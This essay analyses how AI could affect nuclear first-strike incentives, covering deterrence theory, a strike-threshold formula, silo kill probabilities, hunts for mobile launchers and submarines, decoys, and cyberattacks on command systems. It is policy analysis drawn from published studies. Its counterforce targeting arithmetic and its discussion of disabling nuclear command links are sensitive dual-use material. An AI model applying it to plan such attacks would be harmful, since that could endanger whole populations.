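# How AI Could Change the Temptation to Strike First in Nuclear, Chemical and Biological Conflict

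## What makes a state want to strike first, and what normally stops it?

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if the attacker expects retaliation. A first strike aims to prevent retaliation by destroying or paralysing the enemy's most destructive weapons before the enemy can use them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and none has ever launched a nuclear first strike on another.

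Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* defines artificial intelligence (AI) roughly as software that does work people once thought needed a human mind. Such software might help an attacker find hidden weapons, make a leader too confident that an attack will succeed, or frighten a rival into moving early. How much this matters depends on what already holds leaders back. Most of the theory about what restrains them dates from the late 1950s and concerns nuclear weapons, though parts of it also apply to chemical and biological ones.

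### Striking first and striking second

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that to deter an attack, a state must be able to strike back in spite of it. Strategists now use the term "second-strike capability" for the ability to absorb a first strike and still retaliate with devastating force. Many Western writers of the 1950s believed that peace was largely assured because nuclear war had become suicide for whoever started it. Wohlstetter thought they had confused the ability to strike with the ability to strike back after an attack. Counting a state's bombs in peacetime reveals little about the second ability. One journalist had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers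 were in ten separate, very strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

He listed six things a retaliatory force must do: run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past its defences, and destroy the targets despite shelters. A force that cannot do all six fails, and the attacker can study them in advance and exploit the weakest point.

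Part of that list belongs to the age of the short-range bomber. Three of the hurdles still mark out the three main ways to defeat a second strike:

- destroy the weapons before they leave
- cut the nuclear command system, meaning the sensors, communications and people through which a state detects a nuclear attack and orders nuclear use (specialists write NC3)
- intercept what the victim manages to fire.

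An attacker can combine a strike on the enemy's missile silos with missile defense. Interceptors that could not stop a full salvo might stop the few missiles that survive an effective strike.

The first two are forms of counterforce, which means attacks on the enemy's weapons and command system rather than its cities. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that a weapon that can only kill civilians gives its owner no reason to strike first. A weapon accurate enough to destroy missiles in their shelters does give such a reason, because it is most useful before those missiles are launched. On this logic, a state should, counterintuitively, want its rival's missile submarines to be hard to find, since a rival that feels safe has less reason to strike early.

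Larger arsenals on both sides can also be harder to disarm, contrary to ordinary ideas of disarmament. Schelling imagined a defender who needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and an attacker each of whose missiles has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker needs a little over 200 missiles if the defender starts with 200, more than 800 if the defender starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if the defender starts with 800. Schelling called this example much too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races. It also assumes one warhead per missile. A missile that carries several can threaten several enemy missiles at once, which shifts the advantage back towards the attacker.

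### What the nine states have

Russia and the United States have nearly 90% of the world's nuclear warheads, several thousand each. China has hundreds and is building more. France and Britain have a few hundred each, India and Pakistan somewhat fewer, and Israel and North Korea probably dozens. These are rough outside estimates, because most of the nine states publish little about their arsenals.

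The United States, Russia and China can all deliver warheads from land-based missiles, submarines and aircraft, and India is building up the same three. France relies on submarines and aircraft, and Britain on submarines alone. Pakistan has land-based missiles and aircraft, while North Korea depends mostly on land-based missiles. Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, but outside analysts believe it can deliver them from aircraft and land-based missiles, and possibly from submarines. These choices reflect concern about surviving an attack. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (James Acton, 2013) found that every nuclear-armed state had road-mobile missiles, missile submarines or both. These weapons were generally less accurate than fixed missiles and carried less, but states presumably accepted these drawbacks because a moving target is harder to hit.

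No treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. New START, the last agreement to cap American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend it largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up. Other states are also adding to their forces. In March 2026 President Macron disclosed a plan to enlarge France's arsenal. Since January 2025 the United States has been pursuing a much larger air and missile defence, the "Golden Dome". A rival could see it as purely protective or as preparation for the third way of defeating a second strike, and the hardware would look much the same in either case.

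### The fear of being second

A state may attack first even if it expects to gain nothing, because it expects waiting to be worse. It launches a pre-emptive strike when it believes the enemy is about to attack, and a preventive war when it expects the enemy to be stronger later and prefers to fight now. The main difference is timing, since a pre-emptive strike responds to a danger hours or days away and a preventive war to one that may be years away.

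The temptation to strike first can feed on the other side's fear. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether two sides that would both prefer peace could still reason their way into war. Its example is an armed householder who meets an armed burglar on the stairs at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each knows that the other may shoot out of fear of being shot.

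Schelling turned this into a small game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. Neither side wants war, but each has some known chance of attacking anyway, through madness, misjudgement or accident. If that chance is 20% for each side, a policy of restraint on both sides is worth 0.64 to each, and attacking an opponent who has that policy is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If the chance is 80%, restraint is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch comes at 50%. If even one side's chance rises above that, the other must attack in self-defence, and the first side, expecting this, attacks too.

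Schelling was looking for a "multiplier", a process in which small fears compound into large ones. He did not find it when he modeled both sides as calculating players. Fear changed neither side's choice until it passed a limit, above which war was certain. The gradual spiral appeared only when he modeled the players as nervous people, each more likely to shoot as the other looked more frightened. Real crises presumably involve some calculation and some nervousness.

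States have feared that an enemy would strike first. According to Acton, Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied entirely on pre-empting an American attack, partly because Moscow was convinced that Washington also planned to pre-empt. Early American plans did rely heavily on pre-emption. In October 1969, during a border crisis with the Soviet Union, China's defence minister Lin Biao put Chinese nuclear forces on alert because he thought a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent.

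A state that fears losing its weapons on the ground can adopt launch on warning, which means firing back when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has landed. This protects its ability to retaliate without requiring it to strike first on purpose. But a false alarm could trigger a launch, and false alarms can have trivial causes. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a scholarly roundtable, retells an example from *The Limits of Safety*, a history by the political scientist Scott Sagan. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear entered a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and set off alerts across the region. An airfield in Wisconsin sounded the wrong alarm, which signaled the start of a war, and an officer caught the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptor aircraft took off.

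### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is the usual name for a situation in which no side has a strong reason to use nuclear weapons first, even in a crisis. Governments use the phrase loosely. Acton reports three senses: the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them, the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and a generally peaceful world. The two wider senses are of little use here because they mix the temptation to strike first with every other cause of war.

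Acton uses a narrower definition, under which a deterrence relationship is stable if neither side has, or believes it has, a reason to change its forces out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. A frightened state can react within minutes by firing, within days by raising its alert level, or over years by building more missiles, and Acton treats all of these as the same phenomenon at different speeds. One of his examples is Nikita Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba in 1962, after learning that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan the summer before. That discovery seems to have been part of his motive. Acton's definition leaves out a leader who is not afraid but attacks because he expects to get away with it, whom the broader wording above includes.

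Stability in this sense removes the pressure to shoot first just to be first, but it doesn't rule out war. Horowitz points out that a state may still deliberately fight over something it regards as a core interest.

### A rule for the decision

Wohlstetter called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks", and a simple rule can express the comparison. Let $p$ be the perceived chance of success, the probability that a leader assigns to the attack working. Success means that no retaliation worth the name follows. Let $W$ be what the leader gains from success, $L$ what retaliation costs if the attack fails, and $S$ the value of waiting, measured against a peace that simply continues as it is. The leader strikes if

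$$pW - (1-p)L > S.$$

The left side is the average result of attacking: the gain weighted by its probability, minus the loss weighted by its own. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives

$$p > \frac{L+S}{W+L}.$$

The fraction on the right is the strike threshold, the lowest perceived chance of success at which this leader would attack first.

For a base case, take $W=10$, $L=1000$ and $S=0$. Retaliation is then a hundred times as bad as victory is good, and waiting brings no loss. The threshold for attacking is 1000/1010, or 99.0%. A leader who is 90% sure of success faces an average result of 9 − 100 = −91 and does not attack. At 99.5%, the average is 9.95 − 5 = 4.95, and attack looks worthwhile. These values are illustrative, not measured, and only the ratios between them affect the decision.

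The nearest precedent is a footnote in Schelling, which sets the odds that the enemy will attack against a ratio of two costs, that of wrongly attacking and that of wrongly failing to attack. The rule here has the same form if one rewrites it as odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{L+S}{W-S}.$$

The top of the right-hand fraction is what the leader loses by attacking when the attack fails, and the bottom is what he misses by waiting when it would have worked. In the base case he needs odds of better than 100 to 1. (Schelling's probability concerns what the enemy will do, while $p$ concerns whether one's own attack works, so the two rules share a structure and not a subject.)

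Deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation, works mainly by keeping $L$ large. Deterrence by denial lowers $p$ by making the attack unlikely to work. A secure second-strike force keeps $L$ large and also lowers $p$.

The record of military forecasting suggests that a sober leader would rarely be 99% sure of an operation that nobody has ever carried out. Wohlstetter described colleagues reviewing old claims about missiles and aircraft and finding large errors, nearly all of them optimistic. The estimated cost of one missile, for example, had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. But he warned against taking comfort in this, because the attacker's uncertainty differs from the defender's. An attacker can watch the defender for years and choose the day when it is least uncertain.

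$S$, the value of waiting, is the term people most easily forget, but it can outweigh the others. A leader who values the present peace has a positive $S$, and once $S$ reaches $W$ the threshold is 100% and no odds justify a strike. If waiting looks dangerous, $S$ turns negative, which is how the rule accounts for both pre-emption and preventive war. Wohlstetter thought Soviet leaders might fear, among other things, defeat in a peripheral war, revolt spreading from the satellite states, and an American attack. If the expected loss from waiting is 500, then $S=-500$ and the threshold drops from 99.0% to 49.5%. If $S$ falls below −1000, the leader strikes at any odds.

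The rule leaves out moral restraint, which may be why some leaders would never make the calculation. It treats the state as one person, with no allies to consult, protect or fear losing. It also treats success as all or nothing, but a real strike might leave the enemy with three warheads or thirty, and the leader would have to decide which counted as failure. Wohlstetter considered this an open question because the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. The rule also doesn't cover limited nuclear use meant to scare an opponent into backing down, which Acton considers much more likely in a crisis than an all-out disarming attack.

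Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that nuclear states do not share one idea of deterrence, and that Russian thinking gives more room to coercion, deliberate ambiguity and early escalation than Western thinking does. This is a good reason not to estimate one state's $W$, $L$ and $S$ by assuming it thinks like another. It is less of an objection to the form of the rule, which only requires that a leader compare attacking with waiting.

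### Where AI could enter

AI could change the true value of $p$. Wide surveillance, swarms of long-range drones and very fast munitions might together make even mobile missiles and submarines somewhat more vulnerable, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, and cyberattacks might cut the weapons off from the people who give the orders. The defender can also use AI, for example to secure its networks, so the true $p$ could fall instead.

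However, a leader acts on the perceived $p$, which can differ from the true $p$. Horowitz expects new military technology to pass through "hype periods", when users think it better than it is, and later through "trust gaps", when they think it worse. In the base case, a leader who believes $p$ is 99.5% attacks even if it is really 60%. Underestimating $p$ is safer, because a leader who doubts a weapon is not tempted to strike first with it, even if it would work 99.9% of the time.

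The third route is a change in how a leader weighs $W$ and $L$. Leaders already differ in what they want and what they fear to lose, and one who put $L$ at 100 instead of 1000 would need only 90.9%. Tools that shorten the time to decide or make leaders overconfident could shift those weights during a crisis. So could a belief that the victim would hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces with nuclear weapons, a possibility that the roundtable's introduction raises. A leader who believed this would expect less retaliation even if the victim's arsenal were unchanged.

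The last factor is $S$. A state that expects a rival's AI to expose its submarines or cripple its command system has a reason to act before that happens, even if the rival has no such plan and the technology never works. It may instead adopt launch on warning, or give field commanders advance authority to fire. Horowitz thinks states will take fewer dangerous risks with AI in nuclear systems the more confident they are in their own second strike. If so, the danger is greatest among states that already feel exposed. Their precautions look to a rival like preparations to fire, so they lower the rival's $S$ too.

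## Could AI help find and destroy an enemy's hidden nuclear weapons?

A disarming strike has to destroy almost all of an enemy's weapons. States make this difficult by hardening their weapons, hiding them, or building so many that some are bound to survive. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that computers were weakening the first two defenses by making missiles more accurate and sensors better, while arms cuts since the Cold War had left fewer weapons to destroy. The article predates most of today's AI, and much of its argument doesn't depend on AI. AI matters mainly for finding hidden weapons, because an attacker already knows where the silos are.

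### Silos

A silo is an underground concrete shaft that holds a missile ready to fire. It cannot move, so its survival depends on how close a warhead lands and how large the explosion is. The standard formula for the chance $K$ that one warhead destroys it is

$$K = 1 - 0.5^{(r/m)^2}$$

where $r$ is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion wrecks the silo, and $m$ is the average miss distance. (The average is a median, so half of all warheads land closer than $m$.) When the two distances are equal, $K$ is 50%. If the lethal radius is twice the miss distance, $K$ rises to 94%, and if it is half, $K$ falls to 16%.

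Accuracy matters more than explosive power. A warhead's lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, so halving the miss distance helps an attacker about as much as making the explosion eight times larger.

In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo, and by 2017 it had about a 90% chance, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief that Lieber and Press drew from their article. They credit better missile guidance and more precise measurement of each submarine's own position. If only accuracy changed, the formula implies that warheads landed about five times closer to their targets in 2017 than in 1985. The brief concludes that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 hardened silos.

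Inside Science, a science news service that reported on the work before publication, gave the modern figure as 80%. The difference looks small but matters a good deal to an attacker who wants all 200 silos, if each warhead works or fails independently of the others:

| Warheads per silo | Silos left on average, at 80% | Chance that none is left, at 80% | Silos left on average, at 90% | Chance that none is left, at 90% |
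|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | about 0 | 20 | about 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.03% | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 73% | 0.02 | 98% |

Cold War planners could not pile on warheads like this because of "fratricide", in which the explosion of one warhead destroys or deflects the next. *Article Review 88* (Ludvik, 2017) summarizes Lieber and Press's argument that better accuracy reduces this problem. In 1985, about a quarter of American land-based missiles and nearly all submarine-launched ones would have missed a silo and exploded too far away to destroy it. Modern warheads that fail do so in flight rather than by missing, so a second or third can follow without running into the explosion of a near miss.

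Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads and explode them high enough to avoid most of the fallout. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a Substack essay by pimpale, estimates that this could cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. A leader unwilling to kill millions might consider such an attack more seriously.

Little of this needed AI, and silos have long been known to be vulnerable. According to pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that the new MX missile might, on generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Launch on warning still protects silo missiles, but there may be too little time for it. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, and pimpale estimates that leaders need at least fifteen to assess a warning and order a response.

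### Mobile launchers

A mobile launcher is a heavy truck that carries and fires a missile. It is far more fragile than a silo, so the hard part for an attacker is finding it. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles even though it controlled the air. Lieber and Press think the same hunt would go better now because of radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster links to commanders.

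Such a hunt has five steps. A sensor has to look at the right place, a person or machine has to recognise the launcher, and the attacker then has to track it, send its location to a weapon, and get the weapon there before the launcher moves away.

AI helps most with recognition and tracking. Software can examine far more images than human analysts can, and Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks algorithms could combine several kinds of intelligence quickly enough to track targets in near real time. They could also suggest where to look next. But software cannot shorten a missile's flight or bring a satellite overhead sooner, which would take more satellites. It also does little to make up for drones lost to enemy air defences.

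A rough calculation shows how much the flight time matters. Suppose a launcher drives at 50 km/h, and a warhead can wreck it from 3 km away. If recognising the launcher and ordering the shot takes 20 minutes and the missile flies for another 20, the launcher could be anywhere within 33 km of where the satellite saw it when the missile arrives. Covering that circle would take about 120 warheads. If AI cuts the first 20 minutes to 2, the radius shrinks to 18 km and the number of warheads to just under 40. Even with instant processing, the attacker would still need about 30.

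These numbers are illustrative, and a launcher that must keep to the roads is easier to cover. The numbers also don't apply if the attacker can correct the missile's aim in flight, keep an armed drone overhead, or strike while the launcher is parked. Each of these options needs hardware in the right place, and AI only makes that hardware more useful.

Recognizing launchers is also difficult because they are rare and trucks are common. If there were 100 launchers among a million trucks of similar size, a program that spotted 99% of the launchers and mistook one truck in a thousand for a launcher would find 99 launchers, miss one, and report about 1,000 false targets. A better program that mistook only one truck in 100,000 would still miss one launcher but would report only about ten false targets.

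It would also be hard to know how well the program worked. Horowitz notes that doubts about fully validating AI in critical systems are already a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military. The owners of a program for hunting launchers could test it on the enemy's peacetime habits, but they could hardly test it on the hiding places the enemy was saving for a war.

The odds of finding hidden launchers also depend on geography. Lieber and Press mapped how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads and found its launchers very exposed. As Ludvik points out, they concede in a footnote that the result does not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

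An attacker may also not need to track mobile launchers. Russia and China keep theirs in garrison in peacetime, according to Pimpale, and a launcher there is a fixed target. Tracking matters once the launchers have dispersed, usually during a crisis. A state that fears a surprise attack therefore has good reason to disperse them early, which is another precaution that a rival could misread.

### Missile submarines

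A missile submarine on patrol is the hardest of the three to find. Seawater absorbs radio waves and light over short distances but carries sound a long way, and every nuclear-powered submarine makes some noise, both from its propeller and from the machinery that turns reactor heat into motion. Passive sonar picks up that noise without revealing the searcher. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that a submarine can generally hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the submarine, so its captain has time to move away.

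Submarines have become quieter and therefore harder to hear. Stefanick finds that passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking for all submarines, despite better sonar and signal processing. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

AI might pick out patterns in this noise that older software misses. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), the newest thorough study, examined the technologies that analysts most often expect to expose submarines: quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. Sanchez found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and only incrementally. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

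Much better software would not make sonar much better at detecting submarines, because of false alarms. A sonar system that searches a large area must classify sounds as submarine or background noise thousands or millions of times an hour. At a million classifications an hour, an error rate of one in 10,000 produces 100 false alarms. The operators can make the system less sensitive, but then it misses real submarines. A longer row of microphones or a longer listening time helps up to a point, after which fluctuations in the ocean scramble the signal.

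A tracking program can also link false contacts into false tracks, which look just like real ones. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. The program cannot change the noise of the sea, the speed of the target or the quality of the sensor. These limits are probably the best reason to doubt that AI alone will make the ocean transparent.

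#### The size of the search

A submarine that keeps moving may slip into water that the hunter has already searched. The chance of finding it in time $t$ is therefore roughly

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/T},$$

where $T$ is the time a perfect sweep would need to cover the whole area once. After one such period the chance is 63%. A 95% chance takes about three periods and a 99% chance more than four and a half, even with a sensor that never raises a false alarm and a submarine that makes no effort to evade. An attacker who had a 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines would have only a 60% chance of finding all ten, and would still have to know where every one of them was at the moment of attack.

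American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Suppose an underwater drone could hear one from 5 km away while cruising at 10 km/h. It would sweep 2,400 square kilometres a day, so sweeping 30 million square kilometres once a day would take 12,500 drones that never broke down. Halving the detection range would double the number needed. Much cheaper production could make such a fleet affordable, but false alarms would still be a problem.

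After finding a submarine, the hunter must still follow it, perhaps for weeks. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound and at best a rough idea of its distance. The follower has to manoeuvre much more than its target to work out a position from directions alone, so it needs to be faster while staying quiet. Drones typically lack a nuclear submarine's endurance. Several could share the work, but they would have to communicate, which can reveal their presence. For these reasons Stefanick thinks reliable covert trailing by drones is unlikely for the next decade or two.

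An enemy could try to attach a beacon to a submarine in port instead of searching for it at sea, but the owner controls the port and can inspect the hull. The owner could also notice any signal strong enough for a distant enemy to pick up.

#### Combining sensors

Sensors can sometimes detect a submarine without relying on sound. Its steel hull, about 170 metres long, slightly distorts the earth's magnetic field. Its turbulent wake can, in some conditions, change the surface enough for a satellite's radar to detect. A laser fired down from an aircraft might detect the submarine directly if it is shallow. These signals are all weak. The magnetic distortion is detectable only from nearby, and laser light fades quickly with depth. Stefanick found no available evidence that satellite radar could reliably search for and track submarines that stay deep and slow.

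Sensors could do better together than singly, and AI has the most to add in combining them. If two unrelated sensors each raise a false alarm in one patch of sea out of a thousand, both will do so in only one patch out of a million. But if each sensor catches half the submarines, requiring both to agree catches only a quarter. A good program would miss fewer submarines by weighing faint evidence from every sensor before deciding anything. It would need something close to the raw data, though, not just a short report from each sensor.

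Getting the data out of the water is a serious bottleneck. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* takes the threat more seriously than Stefanick does and suggests AI could eventually coordinate swarms of sea drones to follow submarines on patrol. But it too calls real-time data transmission from deep water a distant aspiration. A drone could instead surface to report or plug into an underwater station, but either would take time, and the submarine would have moved on.

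Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's in London, is much less reassuring. He thinks submarines will no longer move unseen, because the ocean "is becoming transparent to the eyes of machines". *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, describes a five-layer Chinese network across the western Pacific that runs from the seabed to space. In exercises near Vladivostok in August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared tracks and ocean data in real time.

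This kind of network may protect submarines more than it exposes them. American missile submarines can stay thousands of kilometres away from it, but American attack submarines, which hunt other submarines, would have to pass through it to reach China's submarines. Stefanick's main argument is that new sensors will help defenders sooner than hunters, because they are easier to install and maintain close to home than in distant oceans.

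He illustrates this with two simultaneous searches. An attack submarine looks for a missile submarine while the defender's sensors look for the attack submarine. If the defender is three times as likely to detect its target in any given hour, it has a 3/(3+1), or 75%, chance of finding the attack submarine before the attack submarine finds the missile submarine. The defender can improve these odds by adding sensors. Even if a missile submarine's crew doesn't know they are being followed, they can regularly pass over friendly sensors and draw the follower into range.

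#### Whose submarines?

Stefanick concludes that American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. Lieber and Press argue that such submarines have been vulnerable before, since at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Those Soviet submarines were much noisier than the American ones following them, and Stefanick thinks so large an advantage is very unlikely to return. The number of American attack submarines, which do the trailing, also fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

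Cote (2019) warns against generalizing about submarine survival, which depends on whose submarines they are and who is looking for them. The American case is the clearest. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected in *New Era or New Error?* that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were vulnerable. Nothing published since seems to provide one.

Russian and Chinese submarines are easier for the United States to detect and have to leave ports close to American allies. Both countries compensate by keeping them in "bastions", nearby seas that their own ships, aircraft and mines protect. Russia's newest submarines may be almost as quiet as American ones. China's are probably noisier, though a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough for the navy to count on finding them once a crisis began.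 These judgements rest on public information, and the best evidence on both sides is secret.

### Deception

A defender can also deploy decoys for the enemy's sensors to detect. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI helps with deception as much as with detection. A program that has learned what a launcher looks like on radar can also help design a convincing fake. AI can likewise help imitate the sound of a submarine, which a cheap drone could play through a loudspeaker.

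Decoys multiply the attacker's targets. Suppose 100 launchers hide among 900 fakes, and the attacker's software rules out 90% of the fakes. That leaves 190 targets, few enough for a large arsenal to strike. But if the software also rules out 1% of the real launchers, one launcher on average escapes the attack. The attacker could avoid this by striking anything doubtful, but that would take many more warheads.

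Jamming fills a sensor with noise or cuts the link that carries its data. The attacker will usually notice, but that does not recover the lost data. Moving the launchers makes old information about their location useless. Tunnels and sheds hide launchers from satellites, so the attacker has to guess which exit they will use.

Small, deliberate changes to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it even when a person sees nothing wrong. A defender might paint patterns that do this on a launcher to disguise it, or on a school bus to make the network classify it as a launcher. This is harder in practice than in the laboratory, because the angle and light keep changing and the defender may not know which program the enemy uses.

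Better detection makes a good decoy more expensive. An inflatable truck may fool a camera but not a radar or a heat sensor, and a decoy that fools all three costs more. Geist and pimpale disagree mainly about who adapts faster. In pimpale's scenario, a state with much better AI could answer each new countermeasure before the defender could invent the next. Yet pimpale also grants that a defender can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. Even with faster research, an attacker that has been successfully deceived sees the same thing as one that has found every weapon, and it learns which is true only after attacking.

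### Why nearly all is not enough

If an attack has $N$ independent targets and destroys each with probability $q$, the chance that none survives is $q^N$. Even a high success rate per target can therefore leave almost no chance of destroying hundreds of targets. The last two columns give the success rate per target that an attacker needs for a 95% chance of destroying them all, and for the 99.0% chance that the leader in the earlier base case required before striking.

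| Independent targets | Total success if $q$ is 99% | Total success if $q$ is 99.9% | $q$ needed for 95% | $q$ needed for 99.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 95% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 99.74% | 99.95% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 99.98% | 99.997% |

Each $q$ covers the whole chain from finding the weapon to destroying it. If the chain has five links, as it does for mobile launchers, a 95% chance of destroying all 300 targets requires each link to work about 99.997% of the time. Improving one link, such as recognition, does not help much if another fails once in a hundred tries.

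An attacker has an easier task if it can tolerate a few targets surviving, perhaps because it has missile defence. With 300 targets and a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance that no more than three survive is about 65%, compared with 5% that none survive.

#### Shared failures

Real failures are seldom independent. Leitenberg (2026), a study of American counterforce against the Soviet Union, lists bias among the constraints on such an attack. Bias is an error that pushes a whole salvo off target in the same direction, so it can spoil hundreds of shots at once. AI brings similar errors, because if one program reads all the images, a new type of camouflage that fools it once may fool it everywhere.

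Suppose that on nine days out of ten the attacker's information is accurate and $q$ is 99.99%. On the tenth day the enemy has done something unexpected and $q$ is only 90%. The average is still about 99%, but the chance of destroying all 300 targets is now 87% instead of 5%, because the failures are concentrated on the tenth day, when about 30 weapons would survive.

So the simple calculation can underestimate the chance of a perfect strike. But shared failures also limit how high that chance can go. If there is a 10% chance that the enemy has done something the attacker's software cannot cope with, no improvement in missiles or sensors will raise the chance of total success much above 90%. The leader in the base case would have to believe the chance of any such surprise was below 1%. Tests could hardly justify that belief, since they can only include tricks the attacker has already thought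 of.

#### Small arsenals

The same arithmetic makes small arsenals more exposed. Exposure depends on the number of separate targets rather than the number of warheads, and a submarine carrying dozens of warheads is one target. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol, so an enemy would have to destroy only a handful of targets: that submarine and the rest of the fleet in port. An enemy facing 300 dispersed launchers would need a near-perfect success rate. One submarine in the open Atlantic may still be safer than many launchers in a small country, because safety also depends on how hard each target is to find.

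The Belfer Center brief expects the gap to widen between strong nuclear states, which can afford to keep their forces safe, and weaker ones, which will struggle to. It also concludes that further arms cuts could be destabilising, because a treaty that reduces only nuclear weapons leaves fewer targets while the sensors and conventional weapons aimed at them keep improving.

North Korea, with its small territory and far stronger opponent, is the obvious example of a weak state under this pressure. France and Britain, by contrast, have powerful allies, so an attacker might have to disarm the United States in the same hour. Ludvik adds that small arsenals have never been certain to survive an attack, and that stronger enemies have considered destroying them during crises but did not launch a disarming strike. He attributes this mostly to the fear of conventional retaliation, and also to alliances,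 norms and geography, none of which depends on whether the weapons can stay hidden.

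## Could AI stop the surviving weapons from being used?

A weapon that survives a first strike is useful only if someone can order its launch and it can reach its target. An attacker that has failed to find every submarine and mobile launcher may still hope to block the order or shoot down whatever the victim fires. Blocking orders is partly a software problem, and AI is already good at software. Missile defence also requires building, testing and launching thousands of machines.

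### Blocking the order

The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 smaller systems, according to Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. She and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed AI and deterrence on the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026. These systems include satellites that look for the heat of a missile launch, ground radars, command posts, and communications stations on the ground and in space. AI would make little difference to some of them, such as command bunkers about 700 metres underground, which would probably survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knew their exact location. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible danger.

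Large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider read, alter or stop what a computer is doing. AI can now find such flaws. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) cites Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as evidence. In a nuclear command system, a flaw might let an attacker disable a warning sensor or delay an order. Pimpale doubts that anyone could take over a warning system outright, and expects confusion and delay instead.

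Even a short delay could make the victim lose its silo missiles, which it has to fire before the attacking warheads land. A delay would matter much less for submarines, whose crews can wait for weeks. A cyberattack therefore cannot disarm a state by itself, but it could give the attacker more time to carry out the rest of a first strike.

States protect their command systems partly by keeping many of the computers disconnected from the internet, which is called air-gapping. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that thorough air-gapping could keep out disabling cyberattacks even from an early superintelligence (an AI that outperforms people in every strategically important field). Pimpale points out that air gaps can fail, as when the Stuxnet virus spread to isolated computers. But they make it hard for an attacker to explore a system unnoticed, and an owner who notices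 an intruder can repair the flaw that let them in.

Redundancy also makes orders harder to block. If an order can travel over five independent channels and the attacker has a 90% chance of blocking each one, the chance of blocking all five is only 59%. The channels would not be independent if they all ran the same flawed program, and AI might be especially good at finding flaws that many systems share. States guard against this by using different software and radio frequencies, and some of the equipment may not be digital.

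The attacker also has no safe way to test its tools. Winter-Levy notes that a trial on the real network might look like the start of a war, while a trial on a copy is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. AI could therefore raise the actual chance of success without making a careful leader much more confident. A state that discovers an intruder in its command system can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack, so even a failed intrusion may convince it that waiting is dangerous.

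Some states have also arranged for retaliation without fresh orders. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Russia has Perimeter, a Cold War system also known as Dead Hand. Winter-Levy says it was designed to retaliate automatically on signs that the leadership had been destroyed. Pimpale thinks it instead passed launch authority to officers in a bunker, who would decide whether to launch. Danilevich, a retired Soviet general, recalled that planners had briefly considered full automation but thought the risk of accidental war too great.

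Past American presidents gave military officers some of their authority to use nuclear weapons, although the current rules are secret. With such arrangements, killing a country's leaders or cutting them off from their forces may only delay retaliation. Delegating this authority also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake.

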